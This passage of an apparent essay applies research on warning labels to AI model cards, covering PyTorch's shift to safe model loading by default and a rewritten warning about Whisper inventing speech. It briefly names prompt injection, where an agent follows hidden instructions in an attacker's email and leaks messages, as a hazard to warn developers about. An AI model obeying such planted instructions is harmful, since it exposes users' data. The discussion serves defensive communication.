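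Only one of the 37 studies measured behaviour, and none put the warnings on smokers' own packs. Noar and colleagues recommended a trial that did both, and Brewer and colleagues (2016) ran one with 2,149 American smokers over four weeks. Of those with pictures on their packs, 40% tried to quit, compared with 34% of those with text-only warnings. That is a meaningful benefit because smoking is so deadly, but it is equivalent to an r of only about 0.06, much smaller than the effect on intentions.

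Pictures will probably help AI developers less. Wogalter and colleagues report that pictures work best for simple, concrete ideas, and it is hard to draw a model following hidden instructions in an email. A diagram of the route from the attacker's email to the leaked messages might explain the hazard better than a skull or a red triangle. However, such a diagram would help developers understand the hazard, while the cigarette studies tested emotional pictures of a danger that people already knew about.

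Colour and borders attract attention on a crowded shelf or wall. They can do the same in a program's output, but less so in an unopened PDF. Designers also have to use them sparingly. Felt and colleagues kept Chrome's full red background for malware and phishing warnings, which they considered more dangerous, and gave the connection warning a grey background with a red lock. A system card that put every limitation in a red box would make the most important one harder to find. Varying a warning's appearance can slow habituation, but only if people see the warning often enough to get used to it.

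### Writing for the person who has to decide

People respond more to a warning that is clearly about them. In one experiment that Wogalter and colleagues describe, participants complied more when the warning included their name. The emails about Heartbleed had a similar advantage over the news because they identified the recipient's own servers.

A provider can say which products a warning concerns, even though it can't address every reader of a model card by name. A warning that begins "If your agent reads email from outside your company and can send messages" lets a developer check in a few seconds whether the rest applies. It also combines the provider's knowledge that the model sometimes follows hidden instructions with the developer's knowledge of which tools the agent has.

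Microsoft's security designers similarly hold that a warning should be necessary, explained, actionable and tested, according to a summary by Korka and colleagues. An actionable warning appears only when the reader can realistically make a better choice because of it. Much of a system card would not be actionable for the average deployer, though it may still be useful to researchers and regulators. A provider could meet this principle by writing a separate page for deployers.

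The right amount of technical detail also depends on the reader. Carreira and colleagues reviewed 97 papers on security communication and found that people want technical details as a sign of credibility but struggle with the jargon. Chrome addressed this by showing a plain sentence and linking to a technical explanation. The same arrangement might suit a model card read by both a security engineer and the manager of a law practice. However, the review mainly covers ordinary users, and engineers may trust a warning less if they have to click through to the details.

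AI developers who tried RiskRAG did not find its reports significantly more relevant than ordinary cards, so the value of this feature for developers remains unproven.

### How PyTorch stopped relying on its warning

PyTorch is one of the most widely used libraries for building and running AI models. Its function for opening a saved model, torch.load, relied on a file format called pickle. A pickle file can contain commands that run when someone opens it, so opening a model from a stranger could install malware.

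For years, PyTorch's documentation warned that loading a file with `torch.load` could run malicious code, and it told developers never to load files from sources they didn't trust. This was a good warning by the usual standards, because it named both the hazard and the consequence. But sites like Hugging Face exist mainly so that people can download models made by strangers, so to follow the advice strictly, developers would have had to give up much of what they used the function for.

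PyTorch's developers moved away from the warning in stages:

- In October 2022 they added an optional setting, weights_only, which restricts what a file can do when it opens.
- In July 2024 the function began to print a warning when developers had not chosen a setting, and announced that the default would change.
- In January 2025 they switched the protection on by default.

Someone who has never heard of pickle files now gets the protection by installing a recent version, and loses it only by switching it off in their code. This is much better than relying on them to read a page of documentation, and they no longer have to judge which strangers to trust.

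Restricting the loader by default also has drawbacks. Some older model files contain more than the restricted loader accepts, so programs that used to work now stop with an error. A developer in a hurry can get past the error by switching the protection off, perhaps with a line of code copied from a forum. The default also doesn't protect people who stay on an old version.

In April 2025 PyTorch's developers disclosed that a malicious file could run commands in version 2.5.1 and earlier even with the protective weights_only setting switched on. Version 2.6, which made that setting the default, also fixed the flaw. Developers who had chosen the setting in an older version were still vulnerable until they updated.

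No study seems to have counted how many unsafe files people opened before and after PyTorch's change, so it illustrates the method but not the size of its effect. Research on other decisions suggests the effect could be large. Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) combined 58 studies of defaults, from organ donation to consumer choices, and found an average d of 0.68. That is equivalent to an r of about 0.32, or 66% of people choosing an option when it is the default and 34% when it is not. The effect varied a lot between studies, and publication bias may have inflated it. Developers may also override defaults more readily than other people because they know how.

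### Rewriting one sentence

Koenecke and colleagues (2024) found that OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of transcripts. About 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence. They were more common in recordings with long silences, including those of people with aphasia, a language disorder that can follow a stroke.

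A typical model card might cover this with an invented but familiar sentence: "The model may sometimes produce inaccurate output." A hospital supplier would learn almost nothing from it, since every speech-recognition model makes mistakes. A misheard word is often easy to spot, but a fluent sentence that the patient never said is not. Here is a version that uses the evidence above:

Warning: This model can invent speech during long pauses. In one test, about 1% of transcripts contained phrases that nobody had said, some of which described violence. Long silences should be removed before transcribing, and the script below does this. Anyone who puts transcripts in medical or legal records should keep the audio and have a person check the text around every pause.

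The new version is about eight times as long as the old one, so it is justified only if the extra words are useful. The evidence differs for each change.

| Change | Evidence | What is still inference |
|---|---|---|
| The word WARNING | Signal words make consumers see more danger | That developers respond to them |
| A specific hazard and remedy | Smith's full label beat the vague one, and the cryptography warning changed programmers' code | That the wording alone would work in a model card |
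| The 1% figure | Injury statistics help people remember a warning | That remembering it changes the product |
| A bulleted list | People find information faster | Most of the effect on behaviour |
| A ready-made script | People comply more when it takes less effort | That developers would use this script |
| Advice for medical and legal products | Personalised warnings raised compliance in one experiment | That naming an industry has a similar effect |
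| Removing silences | Inventions were more common in recordings with long silences | How many inventions it would prevent |

The last row is the one to check first, because a warning whose remedy doesn't work would give people false confidence. The provider could run the script on recordings with known transcripts and count the inventions before and after. Following the warning's final bullet also takes human checking, the kind of continuing effort that doctors often failed to make. Checking only the pauses should be more bearable than rereading everything, but that is an inference too.

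The provider could also build the script into the software that runs the model, so that it removes long silences by default and marks each cut. Developers would then get the protection without reading the card. But software that detects silence can mistake quiet speech for it, and a patient recovering from a stroke may speak quietly as well as pause. The provider would need to test the default on such patients before switching it on for everyone, because preventing invented sentences this way might delete real ones.
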